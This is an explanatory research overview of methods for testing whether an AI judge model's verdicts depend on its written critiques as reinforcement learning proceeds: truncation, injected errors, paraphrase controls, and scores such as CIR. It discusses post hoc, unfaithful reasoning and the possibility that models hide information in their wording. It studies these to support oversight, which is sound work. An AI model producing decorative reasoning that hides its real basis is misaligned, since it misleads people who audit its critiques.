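# Tracking whether a judge model's verdicts depend on its written critiques during reinforcement learning

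## How a judge is trained and what it means for its critique to be load-bearing

A judge model is a large language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers use judges to score other models on benchmarks and to supply the reward when training other models. In the second role, a judge is called a generative reward model. Older reward models output only a number for each response, whereas a judge first writes a prose critique of the two responses and then gives its verdict, A or B. Readers tend to take the critique as the reason for the verdict. Experiments can test that assumption, which may hold at the start of training and fail by the end.

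*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the task with one comparison, which consists of a prompt and two responses. In the prompt, a user asks for the numbers 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. Response A is the bare list 9.9, 9.11, 9.01, which is correct. Response B is a full sentence, "The answer is 9.11, 9.9, 9.01", which is incorrect. A good judge writes in its critique that B has the better format but the wrong order, since 9.9 is larger than 9.11, and its verdict is A. A weaker judge credits B with better formatting and accuracy, and picks B.

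### Training on verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this method at Meta to train judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They instruct the judge to set out its criteria, compare the responses in detail, write a reference answer where that helps, and disregard the order and length of the responses. The judge then gives the letter of the better response in a fixed format.

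The training data were about 22,000 synthetic response pairs, 17,000 built on real user prompts and 5,000 on mathematics problems. For the user prompts, a language model produced the worse response by writing a distorted version of the instruction and answering that instead. For the mathematics problems, the worse response was a sampled solution with the wrong final answer. The label for each pair therefore came from how the pair was made, and nobody labeled the critiques.

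The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced. It scores each output against other outputs for the same input, so it needs no separate model to estimate how much reward to expect. With J1's setting of five samples, one training step on the sorting comparison would go like this:

1. The judge writes five critiques, each with a verdict. Suppose three end in A and two in B.
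2. The label is A, so the three outputs that chose A earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward (0.6) from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation (about 0.49). The result is the output's advantage: about +0.82 for each correct output and −1.22 for each wrong one.
4. An update to the weights raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the correct outputs and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. A cap limits the size of the update, and many set-ups add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

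The fourth step matters most for the critique. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an output, whether the token is part of a decisive observation, an irrelevant remark or the final letter.

If all five verdicts agree, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this as a problem when every verdict is wrong, but it also happens when every verdict is right. Once the judge reliably picks A in the sorting comparison, the reward for that comparison no longer favours any critique over another. The critiques can still change, because training on other comparisons alters the same weights.

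J1's main reward depends only on the verdict, giving 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a penalty for wrong verdicts and a bonus for correct formatting, but saw no consistent gain from either. Another variant, also based only on verdicts, rewarded the judge only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders.

Training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score from 69.5% to 85.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of agreement with known preferences. Its critiques settled at around 500 tokens and came to include criteria, reference answers and re-evaluations of the responses. Whitehouse and colleagues credit these features for the better verdicts. They may well be right, but in their ablations they varied the reward, the instructions and the output format, and never edited a finished critique to see whether the verdict changed.

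### Two routes from the comparison to the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, and at each point its computation can draw on everything earlier in the text. When the judge reaches its verdict, that includes the critique, but it also includes the original prompt and both responses. The probability of a whole output splits accordingly:

P(critique, verdict | comparison) = P(critique | comparison) × P(verdict | comparison, critique)

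The last factor has two inputs, so the comparison can influence the verdict by two routes. On the route through the critique, the judge writes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11, and the verdict A follows from that sentence. On the direct route, the model's internal processing of the two lists favours A before the critique begins, and the verdict would be A whatever the critique said. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning post hoc when a model generates it after the conclusion is settled. They point out that reasoning can come before an answer without causing it.

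A critique is load-bearing if changing or removing it, with the comparison held fixed, would change the verdict. In practice this is a matter of degree. An edit may lower the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the final letter, and a judge may rely on its critiques for hard comparisons and ignore them for easy ones.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the two routes separately in multiple-choice question answering. They added a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and recorded the probability p of that answer. Write x for the plain prompt and c for the reasoning the model wrote under it, with x′ and c′ for their counterparts when the hint was present. Then, averaged over questions:

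direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out of the prompt but substituting the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. With the professor hint, the two effects were often similar in size, though the balance varied with the model and the task. The same calculation would work for a judge, with the hint replaced by a note that an expert prefers B.

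Verdict-only reward does not capture this split. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected reward reduces to the average probability of the correct verdict, so judges with very different critiques can earn the same reward. Judges can also earn the same reward when their verdicts differ in how much they depend on the critiques. Suppose one judge picks A in the sorting comparison with probability 0.9 whatever it has written, while another writes a sound critique nine times in ten and a bad one otherwise, and always follows what it wrote. Both earn 0.9 on average, though only the second judge's critiques are load-bearing.

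The reward can favor either route when one produces more accurate verdicts. Where a judge cannot find the better response without working it out in writing, GRPO reinforces sound critiques and the habit of following them. The second judge, however, would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 if it learned to pick A even after a bad critique, and its verdict would then no longer depend on the critique. Training on verdicts can therefore remove this dependence wherever the direct route is more reliable.

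### Why a choice between two options makes this worse

A model seldom reaches the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning because there are many possible answers, but a judge choosing between two options can earn the reward half the time by guessing at random. One of the five samples in the sorting comparison, for example, might argue that A is better because it is shorter. Since its verdict is correct, GRPO makes that argument more likely.

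Wang and colleagues measured how often this mismatch occurs, using human-written critiques as the standard. When the verdict was right, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter judge. The corresponding mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems. In one example, the judge correctly prefers the first of two answers about the French Revolution but calls both factually correct, although the human critic had found historical errors in the second. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that outcome rewards reinforce unreliable critiques whenever the choice happens to be right.

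The exact percentages warrant some caution. "Flawed" here means that another language model found too little overlap between the judge's main points and the human's, and Sun and colleagues object that a critique can differ from a reference and still be valid. The figures also don't show whether the critique influenced the verdict. When a bad critique precedes a right verdict, the judge may have ignored the critique, or it may have relied on the bad reasoning and still reached the right verdict.

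### Correct, load-bearing and complete

Discussions of whether a judge's reasoning is "faithful" or "sound" often conflate three properties. A critique is correct if its claims are true and relevant to which response is better. It is load-bearing if the verdict depends on it. It is complete if it names everything that influenced the verdict. A critique can have any one of these properties without the other two, as variations on the sorting comparison show.

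Suppose the judge writes that 9.9 is larger than 9.11 and that B is therefore in the wrong order. This is true and relevant, but this judge favours whichever response comes first and would have chosen A even with the critique deleted. The critique is therefore correct but not load-bearing. Such a bias is realistic. When Whitehouse and colleagues swapped the two responses, their 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of comparisons in one benchmark, even though its training had included both orders.

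Now suppose the judge writes that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 because 11 is larger than 9, and picks B. If it picks A when that sentence is removed, the critique is load-bearing even though it is false. The critique is also incomplete if B's confident phrasing prompted the mistake but the critique never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava found real cases where text carried an influence it didn't mention. Even when the written reasoning did not mention the professor's hint, substituting that reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer in all the small models and tasks they tested.

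A critique can also be complete without being correct or load-bearing, though this is rarer. A judge might settle on B before writing anything, because B is a full sentence and 11 looks bigger than 9, and then report exactly those two influences. The critique would be wrong about the numbers, and deleting it would not change the verdict. Lanham and colleagues allow for this when they note that post hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful.

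Completeness is the hardest of the three to establish because nobody can list every influence in advance, but researchers can plant one and look for its effects. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare summaries and changed only the labels identifying whether a language model or older software had written each one. They showed the judges true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted with the labels.

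Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test whether the written text constrains the answer and do not claim that the text describes the model's internal computation. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, edited single steps in a small model's solutions to artificial lookup puzzles, and the answer changed as predicted 88% of the time. In a stricter test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the same step, and the answer changed as predicted 77% of the time. An edited step conflicts with the rest of the transcript, and the model may be reacting to that conflict, so they advise treating results from text edits as upper bounds.

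### Why the change over training matters

A single measurement of a finished judge is hard to interpret. If removing the critique changes the verdict in only 10% of comparisons, training may have weakened the verdict's dependence on the critique, the model may never have relied on its critiques, or the test comparisons may have been too easy to need one.

Task difficulty alone can change these numbers a lot. When Jia and Mu corrupted one step in the reasoning of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, a wrong answer followed 4% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22% on a test of general knowledge and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Difficulty can also have the opposite effect. In the lookup puzzles of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, a weaker model relied less on its stated steps as the puzzles grew longer, and the activation-based score fell from 68% to 30%.

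Repeating one test on the same comparisons at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the judge's weights) removes much of this ambiguity. The copy from before reinforcement learning supplies the baseline. The comparisons may become easier for the judge as it improves, so a decline in the test results would need careful interpretation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) already describes judges' reasoning on subjective tasks as often justifying a biased decision instead of causing the verdict. Testing a series of checkpoints can help to show whether training on verdicts adds to that problem. Accuracy cannot show this, because it may rise steadily while the verdicts come to depend less on the critiques. In that case, anyone who audits the judge by reading its critiques would get no warning.

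Four kinds of test measure how much a verdict depends on the critique. Truncation cuts a finished critique at a chosen point, and early answering then makes the judge give its verdict immediately, to check whether the missing text mattered. Error injection adds a false statement to the critique, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to check whether the verdict changes to B. Paraphrasing rewords the critique but keeps its meaning, so a verdict based on the content should stay the same. Transplanting replaces the critique with one from another comparison or one that argues for the opposite verdict.

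## Cutting the critique short: early-answering and truncation tests

Truncation followed by early answering is the most direct of these tests. Lanham and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for models that answer multiple-choice questions. Later researchers have kept the procedure and mostly changed the scoring.

### The original experiment

Lanham and colleagues worked with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. For each question they went through four steps:

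1. The model wrote out its reasoning 100 times. The average sample had four sentences.
2. They cut each sample after every sentence. This gave a series of shortened versions, starting with no reasoning at all, then the first sentence, then the first two, up to the whole.
3. After each version they asked for "the single, most likely answer". The model had to answer at once and could not write the missing sentences.
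4. They checked whether this early answer matched the answer that followed the complete reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues then plotted the share of matching answers against the portion of reasoning kept. A curve that starts high and stays high means the model would have given the same answer with little or no reasoning. The area over the curve, between it and the 100% line, summarizes the plot in one number. It is 0 if no cut changes the answer, and it grows as more answers depend on the later sentences. Because samples differed in length, the researchers computed the area separately for each length and took a weighted average.

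| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
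| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks. The rate was low on the science tasks because the model could already answer most of those questions without reasoning.

Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy, so a large area does not mean that the reasoning helped. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the area was the second largest of the eight. The area on HellaSwag was as large as on MMLU, even though reasoning lowered HellaSwag accuracy by almost five points.

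Lanham and colleagues also found that the result of removing all the reasoning predicts the rest of the curve well, so they used that test alone to compare models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the models relied less on their reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier.

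Cutting the text also removes computation, since a model does some processing with every token it writes. To test whether this lost computation matters, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with strings of dots of different lengths. Longer strings did not raise accuracy on any task and slightly lowered it on some. For that model, at least, the effect of cutting the text came from the missing content rather than the lost processing.

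### Results from newer reasoning models

The test gives similar results on recent models, which write far longer reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Depending on the model, the answer never changed between no reasoning and the full text in 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions, 8% to 31% of problems with numerical answers, and 87% to 99% of cases where the model had to pick a tool from a list. A verdict between two responses has the format of a multiple-choice question, but hard comparisons may need as much reasoning as the numerical problems.

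Many of the changes Datta and colleagues saw were brief, with the answer moving to another option for up to three sentences and then coming back. They filtered these out by counting a change only once the new answer had held for several sentences in a row. On multiple-choice questions, this cut the average number of changes per question from between 2.2 and 4.3 to less than one. A judge close to a tie will behave the same way, because a shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 is enough to change its verdict.

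Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the test on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in *Reasoning Theater*. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, early answers usually matched the final one from the beginning. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, early answers started near chance and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. A truncation score therefore applies only to a particular judge on a particular set of comparisons.

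### Causal importance of reasoning

Counting matching answers ignores changes in the answer's probability. If the probability of the final answer rises from 0.55 to 0.99 during the reasoning, every early answer matches and the area over the curve is zero. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) instead use the probabilities to compute a score called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). CIR fell on about half of their tasks when they trained models on final answers alone.

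Take a question with reasoning of T tokens that led to the answer y. Let p_k be the probability the model gives to y when it must answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, "the answer is y" and "the answer is something else", so the divergence takes a simple form:

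JS(p, q) = h((p + q)/2) − ½h(p) − ½h(q)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a two-way outcome with probability p. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1. A CIR near 0 means that the model was about as sure of its answer after the first few tokens as it was at the end.

For a question with many possible answers, this treats all the alternatives to y as one. A judge choosing between A and B has only one alternative to y, so the two-way distribution loses no information as long as the probabilities of A and B add up to 1.

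The sum starts at the first token, so CIR leaves out the version with no reasoning. This omission hardly matters when the opening words carry no content, but it matters a great deal when a judge opens with "Response A is better", because the critique's whole effect may occur within those four words. Anyone who applies CIR to a judge should therefore add the empty critique to the average or report it separately.

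### Adapting the test to a judge

A judge that picks between two responses at random will match its own final verdict about half the time. If its picks stay random until the last sentence of the critique, the match rate is about 50% at every earlier cut, and the area over the curve is about 0.5. The area can be larger only if the shortened critiques tend to favour the response that the judge finally rejects. For a question with five options, such as those in AQuA, the corresponding ceiling is 0.8. Scores for judges are therefore not comparable with those in the table above unless both are rescaled, for example by dividing each by its ceiling.

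Averaging across task formats hides this problem. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) averaged the area over four tasks, two of which had only two options. On a scale of 0 to 100, ordinary reasoning scored 10.8, and reasoning built from subquestions that the model answered separately scored 20.5. The comparison is fair because both methods were tested on the same tasks, but neither could have scored near 100.

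CIR also has a lower practical ceiling. If a judge goes from complete indecision (0.5) to certainty (1), the divergence is only 0.31. Higher values require the judge to switch verdicts.

A better scale for two options is the log-odds of A against B, the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B). It is 0 when the judge gives both options equal probability, positive when it favours A and negative when it favours B. It also separates probabilities that look almost the same. For example, a P(A) of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and a P(A) of 0.98 to odds of 49 to 1.

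The order of the responses needs as much care as the scale. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three judges on 1,120 pairs, showing each pair in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 25% of pairs with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% with Llama3-8B.

Forcing an early verdict can make this worse. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared two ways of getting a verdict from small judges. One let the judge write freely and took the verdict from its text. The other took whichever verdict label had the higher probability as the first token, even if the judge would have begun with some other word. The comparison used 924 pairs on which the judge would not have begun with a verdict in both orders. Swapping the two responses changed which one the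 forced verdict favoured on 89.7% of these pairs, against 47.5% for the written verdict. The forced verdict nearly always went to whichever response came first.

At the zero-length end of a truncation curve, a judge's forced verdict may reflect only a bias toward the first position. If so, the judge had no initial preference based on the responses themselves for the critique to confirm or reverse. Yet a final verdict for the first response would make it seem that the judge had decided before writing, and a final verdict for the second would make it seem that the critique had reversed an earlier decision. Checking the accuracy of the forced verdicts would not expose this problem, because the choice of method changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of the ten conditions that Villuri and colleagues tested.

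Running the comparison in both orders removes most of the position effect. Suppose a judge favours the correct list in the sorting comparison by s on its merits, and favours whichever list comes first by b. Its log-odds for the correct list are s + b when that list comes first and s − b when it comes second, so the average is s. Because the critique refers to the responses by letter, the judge must write a new critique for each order, and the experimenter averages the readings at matching cut points. The position effect cancels exactly only if it is the same size in both orders.

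The adapted procedure for one comparison at one checkpoint looks like this:

1. The judge writes a critique and verdict in each order.
2. The experimenter cuts each critique at sentence boundaries near 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its length.
3. After each cut, the experimenter closes the critique in the judge's usual format and adds the words that normally lead up to the verdict.
4. The experimenter records the probabilities of both letters, including how much probability went to anything else.
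5. The log-odds for the same response, averaged over the two orders, give one point on the curve for each cut.

CIR, as Yu and colleagues define it, would require a forced verdict after every token, or about 500 verdicts per critique for a judge like J1. Cutting only at sentence boundaries requires fewer verdicts and leaves text that reads more naturally.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter tests two checkpoints of a judge on the sorting comparison. A is correct, and both checkpoints end up choosing it. The numbers are invented and combine both orders.

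| Critique kept | Early checkpoint: P(A) | Early: log-odds | Late checkpoint: P(A) | Late: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.97 | 3.48 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 3.89 | 0.98 | 3.89 |

Counting verdict letters would show no difference between the checkpoints, because both favour A at every cut and so have an area over the curve of 0.

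Plotting P(A) as the height of the curve distinguishes the early checkpoint from the late one. If straight lines join the five points, the area under the early checkpoint's curve is 0.25 × (0.52/2 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.98/2) = 0.725, so the area above it is 0.275. For the late checkpoint, the area under the curve is about 0.95 and the area above it is about 0.05.

For CIR, the experimenter compares the probability at each cut with the final 0.98. With 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the critique kept, the divergences are 0.220, 0.123, 0.022 and 0 for the early checkpoint, averaging 0.091. For the late checkpoint they are 0.008, 0.003, 0.001 and 0, averaging 0.003. Including the empty critique raises the two scores to 0.121 and 0.007.

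The log-odds rise by 3.81 between the empty and the full critique at the early checkpoint, and by 1.69 at the late one.

The area falls to about a sixth of its early value, CIR to about a thirtieth, and the shift in log-odds to a little under half. Probabilities near 1 have little room to move, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks small movements further. A reader who saw only the CIR would conclude that the late critique does almost nothing, although it still raises the odds of A from 9:1 to 49:1. Reporting only the log-odds could obscure the fact that the late judge would almost always choose A even without a critique.

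It makes sense to report the raw curve along with any single score. Dependence on critiques tends to fall as accuracy rises, so none of the scores can distinguish a judge that has stopped using its critiques from one that has learned to sort decimals without needing them.

One weakness of log-odds is that they can become enormous. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined a judge that chose among four verdict labels, and reports that when the judge had to answer with a single letter, the log probabilities of the other three letters lay between −24 and −30. If those are natural logarithms, the odds against each were above ten billion to one. A few comparisons like that would dominate an average, so an experimenter should cap the log-odds at a fixed value or use the median.

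### When the curve misleads

If the critique names the winner early, the curve can be flat even when the verdict depends on the critique. For example, a judge might begin with "Response A is better because its order is correct" and then spend nine sentences on details. Every cut after the first sentence leaves that statement in place, and the forced verdict copies it. The curve is flat from then on, although changing the statement to "Response B is better" might well change the verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* describes this copying in judges that had to write their reasoning before the verdict. These judges had already committed to a winner in their reasoning, and the verdict token only transcribed that choice.

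Truncation curves can be especially misleading when comparing checkpoints. If training on verdicts teaches the judge to put its choice at the start of the critique, the curve will flatten even if the verdict depends on the text as much as before. The experimenter should therefore record where the winner first appears in each critique, and look separately at how the verdict changes between an empty critique and one cut after the first sentence.

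Removing stated verdicts before testing also helps. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears word for word when they compute a companion score, in which a second model tries to work out the answer from the reasoning. With a judge, deleting every "A" would ruin the critique, because the letter is also the name of a response. Another language model could instead delete the sentences that state an overall preference and leave the observations that support it, though this changes the text more.

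Even a plain cut leaves text that the judge would not have produced. During training it always finished its critique before giving a verdict, so it may never have given one after two sentences or none. A verdict forced at that point may be a poor guide to what the judge had already computed. Boppana and colleagues found signs of this when they compared forced answers with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. In smaller models, the probe's predictions improved over the course of the reasoning but the forced answers did not, possibly because the forcing prompt was unfamiliar to the model. The forced answers therefore understated how far the final answer was already determined, and a truncation test that relied on them would overstate how much the remaining text mattered.

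Some checks reduce the problem. Forcing the verdict after the complete critique should reproduce the verdict the judge gave on its own, and if it often does not, the forcing prompt is at fault. At each cut, the probability assigned to anything other than A or B shows how unnatural the forced verdict is. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting a similar figure, the share of pairs on which the judge would begin with a verdict without being forced to. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, this share rose from 51% to 68% when they changed the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2, so the labels must stay the same throughout a series. Reinforcement learning also trains the judge to use one output format, which could make an interrupted critique more unusual for a late checkpoint than for an early one.

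After cutting the critique, the experimenter can either force an immediate verdict or let the judge continue writing. Forcing the verdict measures what the judge would decide from the text it has. If the judge continues, it may rewrite the missing part, so this test measures only whether the verdict depends on the particular version that was removed.

Even a forced answer that looks settled can differ considerably from the one the model would have written normally. *VERS* (2026) tested this on 387 questions by letting a reasoning model reason until four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy. Closing the same reasoning at that point and letting the model write its answer normally gave 49.4%. Letting it continue reasoning added about four more points.

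One likely reason is that models keep reasoning wherever the output allows it. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), models whose reasoning was ended very early compensated by reasoning in the answer section, except GPT-OSS-20B, which gave only a final answer when told to. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) treats the effect of the forcing prompt as minor because forced and unforced answers to mathematics problems agreed on correctness in 85.7% of cases. But they disagreed in the remaining one in seven, and a judge may change by less than that between two checkpoints.

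Forcing an immediate verdict is the better main test of whether the verdict depends on the critique, because it holds the available text fixed. A smaller run that lets the judge continue writing would show how much of the effect disappears when the judge can replace the removed text.

### Judges with no critique, or with the critique last

The zero-length end of the curve matters in practice because many developers ask judges for a bare verdict to save money. Feng and colleagues compared bare verdicts with their usual set-up, in which the judge explains its reasoning first. They used 650 questions with six answers each and showed the judge every pair of answers in both orders. The easy version of the test used answers from six models of clearly different ability, and the hard version used six answers from a single model.

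Without an explanation, most judges became less consistent on both versions. On the hard version, consistency worsened by 52% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while a few of the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. This fits the position effect that Villuri and colleagues found. A weaker judge that has not yet worked out which response is better may default to the first one, so its verdict changes when the order does.

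However, consistency is only indirect evidence of dependence. DeepSeek-V3 could be equally consistent with and without explanations and still choose different responses. Measuring dependence requires comparing, for each pair of responses, the verdict given with an explanation and the verdict given without one.

Some judges cannot give a verdict without reasoning first, even when asked to. *SLMJury* (2026) gave judges ten tokens for a quick verdict, and models that always reason first used all ten before reaching one. To get a verdict with no reasoning from such a judge, the experimenter has to insert an empty reasoning section and close it, which is about as far from the judge's training as a truncation can be.

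Another design keeps the critique but puts it after the verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that wrote the critique first, judges that gave the verdict first, and judges that gave only a verdict. Each judge decided whether a single response met a given criterion, such as a point that a good medical answer should include, rather than choosing between two responses. Zhang and colleagues turned the verdicts into rewards, trained small models on them with GRPO, and had a stronger model grade the results.

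The experiments covered two judges, two models in training and four test sets, for 16 settings in total. Verdict-first judges produced the best-scoring model, counting ties, in 12 of them, including all eight with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, but only four of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.261 against 0.260 on a medical benchmark, while others were clear, such as 0.346 against 0.302 on a science test.

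The critiques appear to have influenced the verdicts. If they had made no difference, moving them after the verdict should have left the verdicts much as they were. Instead, judges that gave the verdict first marked more criteria as met, which made them better at recognising criteria that a response satisfied and worse at recognising those it did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the critiques' influence was harmful, because an inaccurate critique can pull a weak judge towards the wrong verdict, and that giving the verdict first protects against this.

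The instructions changed along with the order, so the result is not clean evidence of influence either. A verdict cannot depend on a critique if the judge writes the critique afterwards or writes none. Even so, models trained by verdict-first judges scored higher than those trained by judges that wrote no critique in 12 of the 16 settings, lower in three and the same in one. That difference must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance, and the same causes could account for part of the verdict-first judges' advantage over critique-first judges.

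GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model and normally generates reasoning before its answer. Even a verdict at the start of the answer may therefore follow a long stretch of reasoning, which could explain why the order mattered less for this judge.

The scores of the trained models also depend only indirectly on any single verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that better judgments did not always produce better models, so a change in those scores is weak evidence of how many verdicts changed. Removing the whole critique as part of the truncation test avoids most of these difficulties. The judge keeps its usual instructions and loses only the critique, and the experimenter can check whether the verdict changes on each comparison.

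## Changing what the critique says: injected errors and paraphrases

Injecting an error that makes a sentence in the critique false directly tests whether the verdict depends on that sentence. Cutting the critique short cannot test this if every shortened version still contains the sentence.

### Planting an error

For one comparison, the test has five steps:

1. The judge writes its critique and verdict as usual, and the experimenter records the log-odds of A against B.
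2. The experimenter chooses a sentence to falsify.
3. A second language model writes a false version of that sentence, close to the original in length and style.
4. The experimenter swaps in the false sentence and decides what to do with the sentences after it.
5. The judge gives its verdict again.

The choice in the fourth step affects what the test measures. If the experimenter keeps the sentences after the error, they contradict it, and a later remark such as "so B has the wrong order" can be enough to determine the verdict. Deleting them and forcing an immediate verdict removes that support but gives the judge no chance to object. Letting the judge write a new ending shows whether it builds on the false statement or retracts it. New endings vary between samples even without an error, so this version needs a matching control run in which the judge writes a new ending after the true sentence.

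Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and had the model write the rest. A language model without assistant training wrote the mistakes, at least 80% of which were plausible. In one question, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

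The area over the curve ranged from 0.07 on easy school science to 0.52 on algebra problems. It was larger than the truncation score on all eight tasks, and both measures ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because Lanham and colleagues compared each new answer with the original answer and did not run a control in which the model rewrote the ending after the original sentence.

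### Three edits to the sorting comparison

Suppose the judge's critique of the two number lists reads: "Response B is a full sentence, while Response A is a bare list. However, 9.9 is larger than 9.11. A therefore has the right order and B does not. Response A is better." An experimenter could make this critique false to three different degrees.

| Edit | What the critique now contains | Expected verdict if the critique is load-bearing |
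|---|---|---|
| False detail | "Response A separates the numbers with semicolons" | A, with the log-odds almost unchanged |
| False claim that decides the comparison | "However, 9.11 is larger than 9.9", with a new ending by the judge | B |
| Reversal throughout | 9.11 is larger, A has the wrong order, and "Response B is better" | B, by a wide margin |

If a judge switches to B under the full reversal but stays with A when only the claim about the numbers is false, it may be copying the stated winner. Its verdict would then depend on the critique's conclusion but not on the reason given for it. The edit to the deciding claim matters most to anyone who reads critiques to check a judge's reasons. The full reversal comes close to replacing the whole critique.

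Which sentence contains the error matters more than the size of the error. When Jia and Mu changed a number in a model's reasoning by one, doubled it, or doubled it and added three, the share of wrong answers differed by no more than four percentage points on either of two arithmetic tasks. The error's relevance to the task made a large difference. On multi-step arithmetic, wrong numbers led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for misleading statements in words. On counting and true-or-false logic problems, wrong numbers led to slightly fewer wrong answers than misleading words did, probably because the model did not need the numbers.

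The effect of an injected error also depends on where it appears. Across all the tasks tested, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning produced wrong answers 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. An experimenter comparing two checkpoints should therefore falsify the same kind of claim at about the same point in each critique.

### Rewording as a control

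An injected error changes the critique's wording as well as its truth, so the experimenter also has a second model paraphrase the same part of the critique. If the paraphrase changes the verdict, the judge is reacting to style or to information hidden in the phrasing, and an injected error of similar length might have changed the verdict for the same reason.

Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to test whether a model's choice of words encodes useful information that a human reader would miss, which training could in principle teach it to do. The paraphrasing model wasn't given the question, so it couldn't add its own answer. It reworded only the beginning of the reasoning, because the last sentences usually state the answer, and the original model then wrote the rest. Accuracy barely changed on almost all tasks. But accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in opposite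 directions, so an experimenter testing a judge should measure the shift on each comparison.

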